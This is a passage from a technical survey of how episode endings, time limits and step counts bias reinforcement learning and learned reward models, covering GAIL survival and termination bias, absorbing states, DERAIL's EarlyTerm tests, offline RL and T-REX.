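For years, OpenAI's Gym, a standard interface between agents and environments, made this mistake easy by reporting every ending with a single flag called "done". Many programs stopped bootstrapping whenever that flag was on, which gave truncated episodes the wrong target. Since version 0.26, the interface has returned separate flags for termination and truncation, and the Farama Foundation tells programmers in its guide to stop bootstrapping only when the termination flag is on. The designer still has to decide which kind of ending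 a time limit is, and must include the remaining time in the observation if the limit is part of the task.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reduces the error differently, by letting training episodes run past their nominal limit. If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$, the return still missing after $k$ extra steps is at most $r_{\max}\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, 459 extra steps reduce the missing return to less than 1, out of a maximum possible return of 100.

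Flagging an ending as a termination rather than a truncation can change behaviour even if the reward for the ending is zero. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes robot training in which an expert can press an emergency stop. When the algorithm treated each stop as a termination, the robot's success rate collapsed. The stops carried no penalty, but the robot learned to avoid them above all else because a termination removes all later reward. The remedy was to treat the stops as truncations. An agent may therefore prolong its episodes because their endings are mislabelled, even if its reward model is sound.

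### When the policy needs a clock and the reward does not

The reward functions in Pardo and colleagues' examples do not depend on the remaining time, so these experiments do not show that a reward model should also receive it. In the Last Moment problem, a jump always gives a reward of 1 and a step in state B always gives −1. The deadline limits which rewards the agent has time to collect, so it affects the value function and often the policy.

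| Task | Reward depends on time | Value depends on time | Best policy depends on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Moment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two-Goal Gridworld, three-step limit | No | Yes | No |
| Queue of Cars with a deadline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hopper, limit only for training | No | No | No |

In the gridworld, by contrast, the agent needed the clock to learn correct values but not to choose its actions, because an agent that starts close enough to a goal always has time to finish, and one that starts too far away should never set out.

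A designer can therefore give the remaining time to the policy and value function and withhold it from the reward model. This works if labellers judge segments by partial return, but not if they judge by regret. In the Last Moment problem, a jump with $n$ steps left, counting the jump itself, has a regret of $n-1$. A labeller who judges by regret would accept a jump on the last step but strongly object to one with ten steps left, although both earn one point. A reward model that isn't given the remaining time would therefore receive contradictory labels for the same action. A regret model could explain these labels with a reward that ignores time, as long as it used the remaining time to compute regret.

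Language-model agents now face similar deadlines. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete computer tasks within a budget of steps, tool calls or tokens (the units of text a model generates). The agents could read their total and remaining budget at every turn. Even with this information, untrained models struggled to finish within budget, and training on task success alone worked much less well than training with penalties for exceeding the budget. Agents trained on task success alone could go over budget without penalty, so they had little reason to use the budget information.

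Lamb and colleagues also tried ending each training episode when the budget ran out. The reward for success then doesn't need to depend on the budget, because the environment enforces it. If the agent can exceed the budget but shouldn't, the reward must depend on the budget so that it can penalize overruns. Likewise, a learned reward needs a time input if the agent can finish late but shouldn't.

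The budget also affects which actions are good. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that trained agents' advantage over the original models shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agents had few turns. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the researchers calculated each move's value from the turns remaining. Training with a mixture of budgets made the agents perform well over a wider range.

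### A reward that changes with time

In some tasks, the same behaviour is worth different amounts at different times. *About Time* (2025) expresses these objectives as timed reward machines, which use clocks to set the reward for each event and the penalty for waiting. In one example, the agent earns five points for a first event but loses two points, before discounting, for each of the two time units it waits beforehand.

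Early and colleagues tested whether a model could learn this kind of dependence from labels. In their Timer task, the agent moves around a square for 100 steps. A region called the treasure gives a reward of −1 for each step spent inside it up to step 50 and +1 for each step after that, so the best plan is to wait outside until the reward becomes positive. In the Moving task, the treasure always gives +1 but slides from side to side at a constant speed. In both tasks, the reward model receives the agent's position but not the time.

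For each task, the researchers generated 5,000 trajectories of random moves. In Timer, they allowed at most ten trajectories with the same number of treasure steps before the switch and the same number after it. This gave the models examples of agents in the treasure at the wrong time as well as the right one. A program labelled each trajectory with its true return, and the models learned to predict these returns.

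One model was a memoryless network that scored each position separately and added up the scores. The other three used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The first LSTM predicted only the total, so its reward for a step was calculated from the change in the predicted total. The second produced a reward at every step and summed them. The third did the same but also passed the current position directly to its output layers, leaving the hidden state free to track the past. The table gives mean squared errors on test trajectories, averaged over ten runs.

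| Model | Timer: return | Timer: step reward | Moving: return | Moving: step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network | 130.8 | 0.217 | 22.2 | 0.068 |
| LSTM, total only | 3.2 | 101.8 | 13.0 | 3.033 |
| LSTM, step rewards | 7.3 | 0.263 | 11.1 | 0.069 |
| LSTM, step rewards and direct position | 0.6 | 0.073 | 5.3 | 0.026 |

On Timer, the memoryless network's predictions of the return were typically off by about 11 points, and the best LSTM's by less than one. A memoryless network can give the treasure only one value, which is near zero if agents spend equal time there before and after the switch.

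The table also shows that a model can predict returns well but step rewards poorly. On Timer, the second LSTM predicted returns far better than the memoryless network but was slightly worse at predicting the reward of each step. The first LSTM predicted returns better still, but its step rewards were very inaccurate. Because a policy trains on the step rewards, such a model can reward the agent at the wrong moments.

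In Timer, the best LSTM's hidden states followed a curve that tracked time, with few points around step 50, when the treasure's reward changes sign. In Moving, the hidden state represented both time and the treasure's direction. When the researchers fed hand-written trajectories to the Timer model, its predicted reward for the treasure changed from negative to positive over two steps instead of one.

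They then trained agents on the learned rewards, with the LSTM's hidden state as an extra input. With the best LSTM, these agents performed almost as well as agents given the true reward and the true hidden information, and on Timer they did better. Agents given the true reward but only their position as input performed poorly. So in Timer, both the reward model and the policy need information about the time.

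A program generated the labels, and the researchers knew in advance that time mattered. They limited the hidden state to two numbers because they knew that two were enough. The experiments therefore show that an LSTM can find a dependence on time when there is one and the labels contain the exact return. They don't show whether people's preferences depend on time, or how often a model would rely on elapsed time when it merely correlates with quality. Swapping some of the labels made the test harder, but the best LSTM outperformed the memoryless network until at least 30 per cent were wrong, on every measure except the per-step reward in Timer. However, random swaps don't reproduce the link between skill and duration that makes time a confounded input.

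Another task, Key, comes closer to testing a case where time does not itself determine the reward. The treasure gives a reward only after the agent has picked up a key. An agent is more likely to have the key late in an episode, so time could partly substitute for it as a predictor. The best LSTM's hidden state still separated steps with the key from steps without it. But the agents moved at random and picked up the key at many different times. If skilled agents always picked it up around step 20, elapsed time would predict the reward almost as well as having the key.

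Robots that learn by imitation can rely on elapsed time instead of tracking their progress. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested a robot policy that had to pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Its memory held time-stamped video frames sampled evenly over the episode. Two five-second pauses cut its success from 47 to 16 out of 50, usually because it pressed the button too soon. In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89 per cent accuracy. Speeding up the time stamps without any pause also made the robot stop early, direct evidence that the policy used them.

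Removing the time stamps and retraining did not solve the problem, because frames from the pauses still took up space in memory. Deleting an explicit clock may therefore leave another time signal in place. In Timer, however, the agent should wait for the first half of the episode, so a memory that ignored idle time would fail. Zhang and An make the same exception for tasks in which duration matters. A pause test can show that a model responds to elapsed time, but deciding whether it should requires knowledge of the task.

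### Segments that lose their place in the episode

Early and colleagues' model always processes an episode from the beginning, and its hidden state resets when a new episode starts, but most preference data consist of short segments. Two 25-step clips from Timer can show the agent standing at the same spot inside the treasure, one starting at step 11 with a return of −25 and the other starting at step 61 with a return of +25. Without the step numbers, the clips are identical. A labeller who knows when each took place will prefer the later one, but a model given only the clips must predict a tie. If a model trained on whole episodes had its hidden state reset for each clip, it would treat the later clip as steps 1 to 25 and predict a return of −25 instead of +25.

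A positional embedding doesn't solve this if it numbers steps from the start of the segment. If we cut segments at random from 100-step episodes, the correlation between a step's position in the segment and its position in the episode is 0.31 for 25-step segments, 0.70 for 50-step segments and 0.94 for 75-step segments. If every segment starts at the beginning of an episode, the two positions are the same, so no amount of such data can separate them.

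People often give extra weight to how an experience ended when they remember it, so labellers may pay more attention to the last seconds of a clip. A reward model could learn this as a higher reward for late positions in a segment. If someone then runs that model on whole episodes and numbers the steps from the start, it would reward reaching later steps because of how labellers watched the clips.

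Kim and colleagues avoid that error by giving the model only a short window when they use it. To score a step, they feed in the most recent steps, up to the length of a training segment, and take the reward from the last position. Once the episode is longer than the window, they score every later step from the same position. Any extra reward the model attaches to that position then adds a constant to each of those steps, which is a step-count term. The model also can't distinguish step 60 from step 90 using the window, so on its own this method could not learn Timer from short segments.

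They also trained an LSTM reward model of the type Early and colleagues used on comparisons made by real people. Policies trained on it scored higher on average than those trained on a memoryless reward in maze tasks (24.3 against 20.2) and walking or hopping tasks (71.0 against 62.4), but lower in robot-arm tasks (68.7 against 72.8). These scores do not show whether the labellers cared about time, because an LSTM can also use other information from earlier steps.

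One remedy is to give the model each step's number in the episode. The labeller must know it too, or the labels will contain no information about how a clip's value depends on when it occurs. Adding the step number also brings back the risk that the model will use time as a substitute for skill, so it makes sense only if the designer has reason to think that the reward changes over the episode.

Elapsed time within a segment carries less of this risk and is sometimes the only timing information a task requires. *Chronos Policy* (Wang, Clark and Song, 2026) gave robot policies the times of their observations and planned actions, encoded so that only the differences between times matter. With delays of up to 200 milliseconds, its policy succeeded in 76.4 per cent of attempts to pick objects off a moving belt, compared with 1.8 per cent for a standard policy. On tasks where timing mattered less,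 the time stamps did not reduce performance under normal conditions. But this encoding is the same for a clip from step 11 and a clip from step 61, so it would not help with Timer.

Cutting a segment from an episode can also remove the earlier events needed to interpret elapsed time. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) includes a task in which a robot starts moving only after a target has disappeared from view and must match the target's speed. A clip that begins when the robot starts moving does not show how fast the target was moving, and numbering the clip's steps would not recover that speed. A recurrent reward model could read the episode from the beginning and add up rewards only over the labelled segment. Its hidden state would then contain the earlier events as well as the time, but labellers would still need to see enough of the lead-up to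 judge the clip.

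## Diagnostic tests in which the end of an episode gives away the reward

A simulated robot can learn to stay upright from the way its episodes end. If every step gives a positive reward and the episode stops when the robot falls, the robot loses all later reward by falling. Christiano and colleagues wanted to measure what an agent could learn from human comparisons alone, so they removed such ending rules from their experiments.

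Christiano and colleagues used robot tasks in which an episode normally ends when certain parameters leave a set range, for example because the robot has fallen over. They let the episode continue instead and added a penalty for leaving the range. The penalty was part of the hidden true reward, so the agent could learn about it only through the comparisons.

In the Atari games, the game still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that the episode was over, so the learning algorithm treated all the play as one continuous episode. In some runs, a program supplied the comparisons instead of people. In every game except Pong, the program counted a penalty wherever an episode would have ended, and the agent had to learn this penalty from the labels.

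With the original ending rule, a robot would avoid falling even if its reward model had learned only to give positive rewards. With the penalty, it avoids falling only if the reward model has learned that falling is bad.

### Tasks that one bit can solve

This argument appears in the documentation for the imitation library, which uses the CartPole and MountainCar benchmarks. CartPole gives one point for every step before the pole falls, and MountainCar takes one away for every step before the car reaches the top. Suppose a reward model has learned nothing about either task and gives the same reward at every step. If that reward is positive, the best policy in CartPole is to balance the pole for as long as possible, which is also the best policy under the true reward. If it is negative, the best policy in MountainCar is to reach the top as fast as possible, which is again correct. In each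 task, the reward model only needs to get the sign of the reward right, and a random guess would be right half the time.

Some algorithms are biased towards positive or negative rewards before they have seen any data. In a variable-horizon benchmark, algorithms can then rank higher or lower depending on whether their bias suits the task, and two implementations of the same algorithm can seem to differ in quality only because their biases differ. This matters for the library described in *imitation* (2022), whose main purposes include supplying baselines for other researchers' experiments.

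By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train a reward model in a variable-horizon environment. The check covers preference learning and two methods that learn from demonstrations, GAIL and AIRL. It does not cover behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state, because that method learns from single steps and cannot use an episode's length.

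The maintainers recommend fixed-horizon environments instead. A sister project, seals, provides versions of common benchmarks without episode boundaries or an on-screen score. One of its tools joins several episodes into one. *Don't override terminal observation when using AutoResetWrapper* (PavelCz, 2022) corrected how this tool handles the final observation of each original episode. The agent never acts on that observation, but the joined episode should keep it. If the next episode's first observation replaces it, a reward model may never receive the observation of the fallen robot, which it should score badly.

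### Survival and termination bias in adversarial imitation

Researchers have studied these biases most closely in adversarial imitation learning, which learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons. In GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that an action $a$ in state $s$ came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent earns more reward for steps that resemble the expert's. Two formulas for this reward are common:

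$$r(s,a)=-\log(1-D(s,a))\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(s,a)=\log D(s,a).$$

Because $D$ lies between 0 and 1, the first reward is never negative and the second is never positive. If the discriminator cannot distinguish the agent from the expert, $D$ is 0.5 and the rewards are +0.69 and −0.69.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out that adversarial imitation learning methods usually assign no reward after termination, which implicitly gives the terminal state a value of zero. A reward that is always positive therefore encourages agents to prolong their episodes (survival bias), while one that is always negative encourages them to end episodes early (termination bias).

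An example with a start state, a middle state and a goal illustrates survival bias. The expert moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The agent moves to the middle, goes back to the start, returns to the middle and then moves to the goal. The backward move never appears in the demonstrations, so a fully trained discriminator gives it $D=0$ and a reward of zero. The move from start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so $D=1/2$. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so $D=2/3$.

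The two forward moves therefore earn 0.69 and 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 1.78 for the expert's path and 2.44 for the longer path. The agent that wastes two steps gets the higher return even though the discriminator has made no error. With these rewards, the expert's path has the higher return only if the discount factor is below about 0.73.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) derive a similar threshold for an ideal discriminator that rewards every expert action equally and no other action. An agent can then copy the expert until it is one step from the goal and alternate between bad and good moves forever. This earns at least as much discounted reward as finishing if the discount factor is 0.618 or more, and most systems use a value close to 1.

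### Scores without demonstrations

To measure how much the sign of the reward contributes by itself, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it did. It had no demonstrations, yet its true return reached about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and it outperformed behavioural cloning, which used demonstrations. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward was enough to teach it to stay upright.

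The same formula failed completely on two simulated robot-arm tasks, even with 600 human demonstrations. In one, the arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. The survival bias that had helped on Hopper rewarded delay in these tasks.

AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) uses $\log D-\log(1-D)$ as its reward, which can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents therefore often learned to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

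A much larger experiment supports their explanation. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) reports training more than 500,000 agents, with randomly chosen settings, on ten tasks. In five of the tasks, an episode ended early if the robot fell or dropped a pen, so longer episodes were associated with better behaviour. There, the positive formula did much better than the others when the learning algorithm ignored what happens after termination. The advantage disappeared when the algorithm included an absorbing state, which suggests that the agents had learned largely from the reward's sign and not from the expert.

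### A learned reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues introduced this use of the absorbing state to remove the bias. They add a number to each state that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else. After termination, the expert's and the agent's episodes both continue with absorbing steps, and the discriminator learns a reward for these steps as it does for any other. If the last step before the ending earns $r_{\text{last}}$ and each absorbing step earns $r_{\text{abs}}$, the return from that last step becomes

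$$r_{\text{last}}+\gamma\, r_{\text{abs}}+\gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}}+\dots=r_{\text{last}}+\frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{abs}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Adding the final fraction directly to the last step's reward made training much less stable than letting the algorithm learn the value from the extra steps.

When the absorbing state's reward is also learned, a discriminator that always outputs 0.5 gives that state 0.69 per step, the same as every other state. Every policy then has a return of 69 at a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent gains nothing by prolonging or shortening its episodes. Knox and colleagues' method for comparisons instead fixes the absorbing reward at zero and learns the other rewards relative to it. With a learned absorbing reward, the demonstrations determine whether ending an episode is good or bad, and agents trained this way quickly learned both robot-arm tasks.

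The maintainers of the imitation library object that adding absorbing states corrects the bias but still leaks information about the reward. If the expert rarely falls, the absorbing-state indicator is 1 much more often in the agent's data than in the demonstrations. The discriminator can learn to penalize falling from this indicator alone, without learning anything about posture or gait. All algorithms can exploit the leak equally, which makes comparisons between them fairer but does not show that any of them would work without it.

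The objection applies more to benchmarks than to applications. A researcher testing whether a method can learn unfamiliar preferences needs a task whose ending does not reveal them, whereas an engineer who wants a robot to walk has no reason to hide the fact that falls end the episode.

An absorbing state also cannot remove every difference in timing between the expert and the agent. Orsini and colleagues used human demonstrations of a robot hand opening a door and hammering a nail. The demonstrators decided when they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200. In these tasks, agents did better when the discriminator saw only states and not actions, whereas the opposite was true for most tasks with computer-generated demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the difference in length forced the agent to make similar movements at a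 different speed from the demonstrator's.

### Several ways to end an episode

Kostrikov and colleagues use the same absorbing state for every ending. Jena and colleagues object that some tasks can end in either success or failure. An agent may learn to reach any ending, including failure, if much of its expected reward comes from the absorbing state.

The diagnostic tests used five small gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends early only when the agent reaches the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red door is already open. In DistShift, reaching the goal or stepping into lava ends the episode.

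Jena and colleagues propose using AIRL's formula, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which they call a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative. An ideal discriminator would give $+R$ for an expert action and $-R$ for any other, so alternating between the two would earn no net reward. Stopping early with a wrong action would also reduce the total reward. The table shows success rates in per cent over 60 test episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. "Untrained" means that $D$ was always 0.5.

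| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, $-\log(1-D)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive, untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, $\log D$ | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Negative, untrained | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned absorbing reward | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With the positive reward, the agent failed every task, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. With the untrained negative reward, it solved Empty perfectly without any demonstrations, so success in that task is no evidence that an algorithm has learned from an expert. With the learned absorbing reward, it succeeded in 26 per cent of GoToDoor episodes, about what it would achieve by opening a door at random.

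Jena and colleagues got these results with their own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method, which replaces the original reinforcement learning algorithm with PPO. They describe its training as slow and possibly unstable. Some of the failures may therefore have causes other than the shared absorbing state. In GoToDoor, the neutral reward beat the negative one by only about two episodes out of 60, although its lead was larger in the other two tasks with several endings.

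The neutral reward did badly on some robot tasks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six tasks, with returns scaled so that values near 1 match the expert. The table shows results for three of the formulas on four of the tasks, using GAIL with PPO.

| Reward | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
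| Positive | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Negative | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Neutral | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

All eight formulas worked on HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length. In the other three tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls or leaves its permitted range, and the negative and neutral rewards failed.

Jena and colleagues' argument assumes an ideal discriminator, which may explain the difference. Early in training, the discriminator can reject almost every step the agent takes, so a neutral reward is mostly negative. A Hopper agent can then collect less negative reward by falling over, which ends the episode. The outcome also depends on the algorithm. On a two-legged walking task, Wang found that the neutral reward worked very well with TD3 but poorly with PPO.

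Hopper, Walker2d and Ant are weak evidence for Wang's conclusion that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought. The bias helps the agent in these tasks, so an agent can score well even if the reward is biased. Positive rewards did not always lead to good scores, however. The formula $e^D$, which always gives at least 1, scored 0.56 on Hopper and about zero on Ant. Wang suspects that rewarding steps unlike the expert's this highly harms early training.

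### EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−

Two tasks whose rewards have opposite signs can separate bias from learning. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes such a pair in its set of simple tests for algorithms that learn from human data. Both tasks have three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and a limit of ten steps. Every action in state 0 leads to state 1. From state 1, the agent can return to state 0 or move to state 2, which ends the episode.

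Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. In EarlyTerm+, the best policy alternates between the first two states until the limit, for a return of 10, while the fastest exit returns only 2. In EarlyTerm−, the fastest exit returns −2 and alternating returns −10. An algorithm with a fixed bias will solve one task and fail the other. Only an algorithm that learns the sign of the reward from its data can reliably solve both.

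Freire and colleagues trained each algorithm 15 times on each task. GAIL learned from an optimal expert's demonstrations, and the preference-based method learned from comparisons generated from the true reward. The table shows results for three GAIL implementations and for preference learning.

| Algorithm | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL in imitation | Matches expert | Worse than random |
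| GAIL in Stable Baselines | Matches expert | Worse than random |
| GAIL in Justin Fu's code | Worse than random | Matches expert |
| Preference learning | From random to expert | From random to expert |

The three versions of GAIL were given the same kind of demonstrations, but two favoured survival and one favoured termination. The first two would have looked like the better implementations if tested only on CartPole, and the third would have looked better if tested only on MountainCar.

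Preference learning failed for a different reason. It compared segments of equal length without accounting for early termination. Every step in a task has the same reward, so any two segments have the same total reward and every comparison is a tie. The labels contain no information about the reward's sign, so the reward model keeps its random initial values throughout training. Some agents reached expert performance by luck.

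This is an experimental example of the unidentified constant from the theory of summed rewards. If the comparisons had included segments that terminated early, padded with steps worth zero, the labels would have revealed the sign of the per-step reward. In a four-step comparison in EarlyTerm+, a segment that ended after two steps would total 2, so the labels would favor an uninterrupted segment, which would total 4. In EarlyTerm−, the totals would be −2 and −4, so the labels would favor the segment that ended early.

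### Datasets cut short by failure

Endings can also influence an agent in offline reinforcement learning, where it learns from a fixed set of recordings. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. On several Hopper and Walker2d datasets, some algorithms still learned good policies, which in some cases did better than policies trained on the true reward.

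Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic: they avoid actions that could lead to situations missing from the data. A recording that stops at a fall contains nothing about what happens next, so a pessimistic agent prefers behaviour that continues for a long time in the data, which in these datasets is often good walking or hopping. For the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the terminal transitions from the Hopper and Walker2d data, so the agents did not need an explicit signal of the ending to learn this preference. The HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, and in most cases agents trained on them with wrong rewards did no better than simple imitation.

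A preference-based method could therefore score well on such data even if its learned reward were useless. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a check. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes a similar test, which replaces every reward with zero or the dataset's average to find tasks where performance drops. Performance dropped significantly in a maze task with random goals, so that task does test whether an algorithm has learned a useful reward. On datasets of only expert behaviour, algorithms did not need reward information.

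Recent work has only partly adopted this advice. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mainly uses a different set of tasks, the DeepMind Control Suite, to avoid the effect that Li and colleagues found. But it also includes preference data for the robot hand with the pen, a task that Orsini and colleagues list as ending early when the hand drops the pen. A good result on that task could come partly from the ending rule.

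Other researchers choose the reward's sign to suit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes an imitation method that, in tasks that end on success, subtracts the maximum possible reward from the reward at every step. This makes all rewards negative, so the agent gains by finishing. This is reasonable if success is the only way to finish, but in a task like GoToDoor it would also reward opening the nearest door.

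Benchmarks can also score agents in a way that reduces the effect of step counts. In the mazes of *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025), an agent that takes the shortest path always receives a total of 1, however long that path is. This makes scores comparable between mazes, but an algorithm might still get information from how an episode ends during training.

### When a variable horizon is acceptable

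Real tasks do end, and training on ones that end can be more efficient. Once a robot has fallen and cannot get up, further steps teach it little, so ending the episode leaves more training time for situations where its actions matter. Endings can also be the best available safety information. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) presents a method that learns to reach goals using termination as a one-bit signal of failure. Earlier versions of the method overestimated the chance of reaching future goals because they did not account for the time lost when an episode fails. Correcting this improved both survival and success in navigation and walking tasks.

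The imitation library lets users turn off its error message, and its maintainers give three examples of when this may be appropriate. Researchers may want to study the bias itself, for instance by comparing fixed and variable horizons, and programmers may need to test that the code still runs. The third example is a task with a simple ending rule but a complex goal, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over. Knowing that falls are bad helps only a little with solving the cube, so success would still be informative, but the maintainers say researchers should prominently disclose that episode endings provide this information.

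Fixed-horizon benchmarks are better for testing whether a method has learned what people prefer, but they cannot reveal an error in the constant part of a learned reward. A reward meant for a task with real endings therefore also needs tests like EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, where the agent can choose when to stop.

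## Experiments with reward models trained on ranked trajectories

In many Atari games, better players also last longer. A reward model trained on ranked recordings of games can therefore fit the ranking using either what the players did or how long they kept playing. Two related methods for learning from ranked games, T-REX and Bayesian REX, provide some of the most direct evidence about which of these a reward model learns.

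### T-REX and its sampling rule

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which learns from demonstrations that may all be poor. A person or a program ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. A neural network then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn a reward for each observation, so that higher-ranked demonstrations get larger total rewards. An agent trained on this reward can outperform every demonstration, because the network learns what separates a bad attempt from a less bad one. With 12 demonstrations per game, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games.

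Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut them into segments. For each training example, they drew two demonstrations of different rank, took a segment of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labelled the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration as preferred. They made 6,000 such pairs for each game except Enduro, a car racing game, where they compared whole demonstrations.

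Brown and colleagues required the segment from the better game to start no earlier than the segment from the worse game ($t_i \le t_j$, where $t_i$ is the start time in the worse game and $t_j$ the start time in the better one). They found that this worked better than cutting segments at random, though they give no figures. They suggest that the rule helps because it avoids comparing a late part of a worse game with an early part of a better one, and because it encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress.

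The rule would also let a model predict the labels from a clock. With segments of 50 steps, start times 200 steps apart and a clock slope of $b=0.001$, the clock term adds 10 to the log-odds that the model chooses the correct segment, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent. If both games last 1,000 steps and the start times are uniform over the permitted range, the average gap is about 240 steps, and fewer than one pair in a hundred has equal start times. Any positive slope favours the correct segment in all the other pairs, so a model could fit almost the whole dataset using only the clock.

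Starting both segments at the same time step would cancel the clock's contribution, but it would also prevent comparisons between late and early play. The segment from the better game needs to start later only if the goal is to reward progress. That goal assumes that later parts of a game deserve more reward. This is reasonable in Breakout, where a player clears more bricks as the game goes on, but not when time passes without progress.

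T-REX's network took four consecutive frames as input, with no explicit clock. Brown and colleagues masked the score and the number of lives so that the network could not rely on the score, for example by counting its digits. They also masked other indicators, including the level number in Beam Rider and the oxygen meter in Seaquest. But the frames still showed parts of the game that change steadily, such as the bricks in Breakout and the aliens in Space Invaders.

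The learned rewards followed these changes. In Space Invaders, the screen with the lowest reward came from the start of the game, and the screen with the highest reward showed no aliens left, a state no demonstration had reached. In Breakout, the screen with the lowest reward had every brick in place. These are sensible measures of progress, but a reward that rose with elapsed time would also give the start of the game the lowest reward.

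### Long games in Pong

In Pong, the learned reward matched the true score poorly. Brown and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to the demonstrations and favoured longer games without a significant win or loss.

The reason may be that every demonstration was a loss. The first player to reach 21 points wins, and the best demonstration lost by 6 points, while the average one lost by 15.6. Better players take longer to lose but less time to win. Without any wins in the demonstrations, the reward model had no evidence that shorter games indicate more skill among winners. The agent trained on its reward lost by 2 points on average, which was better than any demonstration.

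The way Brown and colleagues processed the rewards could also have encouraged long games. Before training an agent on the Atari games, they passed each learned reward through a sigmoid function, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. This made the reward positive at every step, which creates survival bias. Even a network that had learned nothing and always output zero would have given the agent 0.5 per step. The paper doesn't include an agent trained on such a constant reward, so we can't tell how much of each score came from the rankings and how much came from the reward always being positive.

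### Ranking demonstrations by when an agent made them

Brown and colleagues also used time to produce the rankings. For three simulated robot tasks, they ranked demonstrations by when in training the agent had made them, without checking how good the demonstrations were, because agents usually improve during training.

This affects the labels, but the network's input did not include when in training a demonstration took place. The demonstrations all lasted 1,000 steps, and the segments all lasted 50 steps and came from random positions, so neither episode length nor position in the episode could serve as a proxy for the ranking.

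The method worked well on two of the robots. With the middle set of demonstrations for Hopper, the policy travelled 11.4 units, compared with 10.1 when demonstrations were ranked by true return and 5.4 for the best demonstration. Across the three robots, the method beat the best demonstration in seven of eight tests. The exception was the four-legged Ant with its better set of demonstrations, where ranking by true return also failed.

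### The No-Op test

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, a method for measuring how uncertain a learned reward is. A network summarises each screen $s$ as 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $w\cdot\phi(s)$. The method samples many sets of weights, favouring those that explain the ranking of the demonstrations well. Each set gives a predicted return for any policy. The mean of these predictions is the best estimate, and the 5th percentile is a cautious one, since 95 per cent of the sampled reward functions predict a higher return.

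Bayesian REX compares whole games instead of segments of equal length when sampling the weights, so the step-count term no longer cancels. If the better games are longer, a small positive reward for every step helps explain the ranking.

Brown and colleagues also rejected any weights that gave the worst demonstration a negative return. They argue that this only shifts the range of returns and does not affect how well the weights explain the rankings. But when whole games differ in length, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which reward functions fit the rankings. The restriction therefore tends to favour positive rewards per step.

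Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the true score. In Beam Rider, a game about shooting enemy ships, the better policies also lasted longer, so a reward that only counted steps would have ranked all four correctly. To check whether the learned reward was only counting steps, they built a No-Op policy, which never takes an action.

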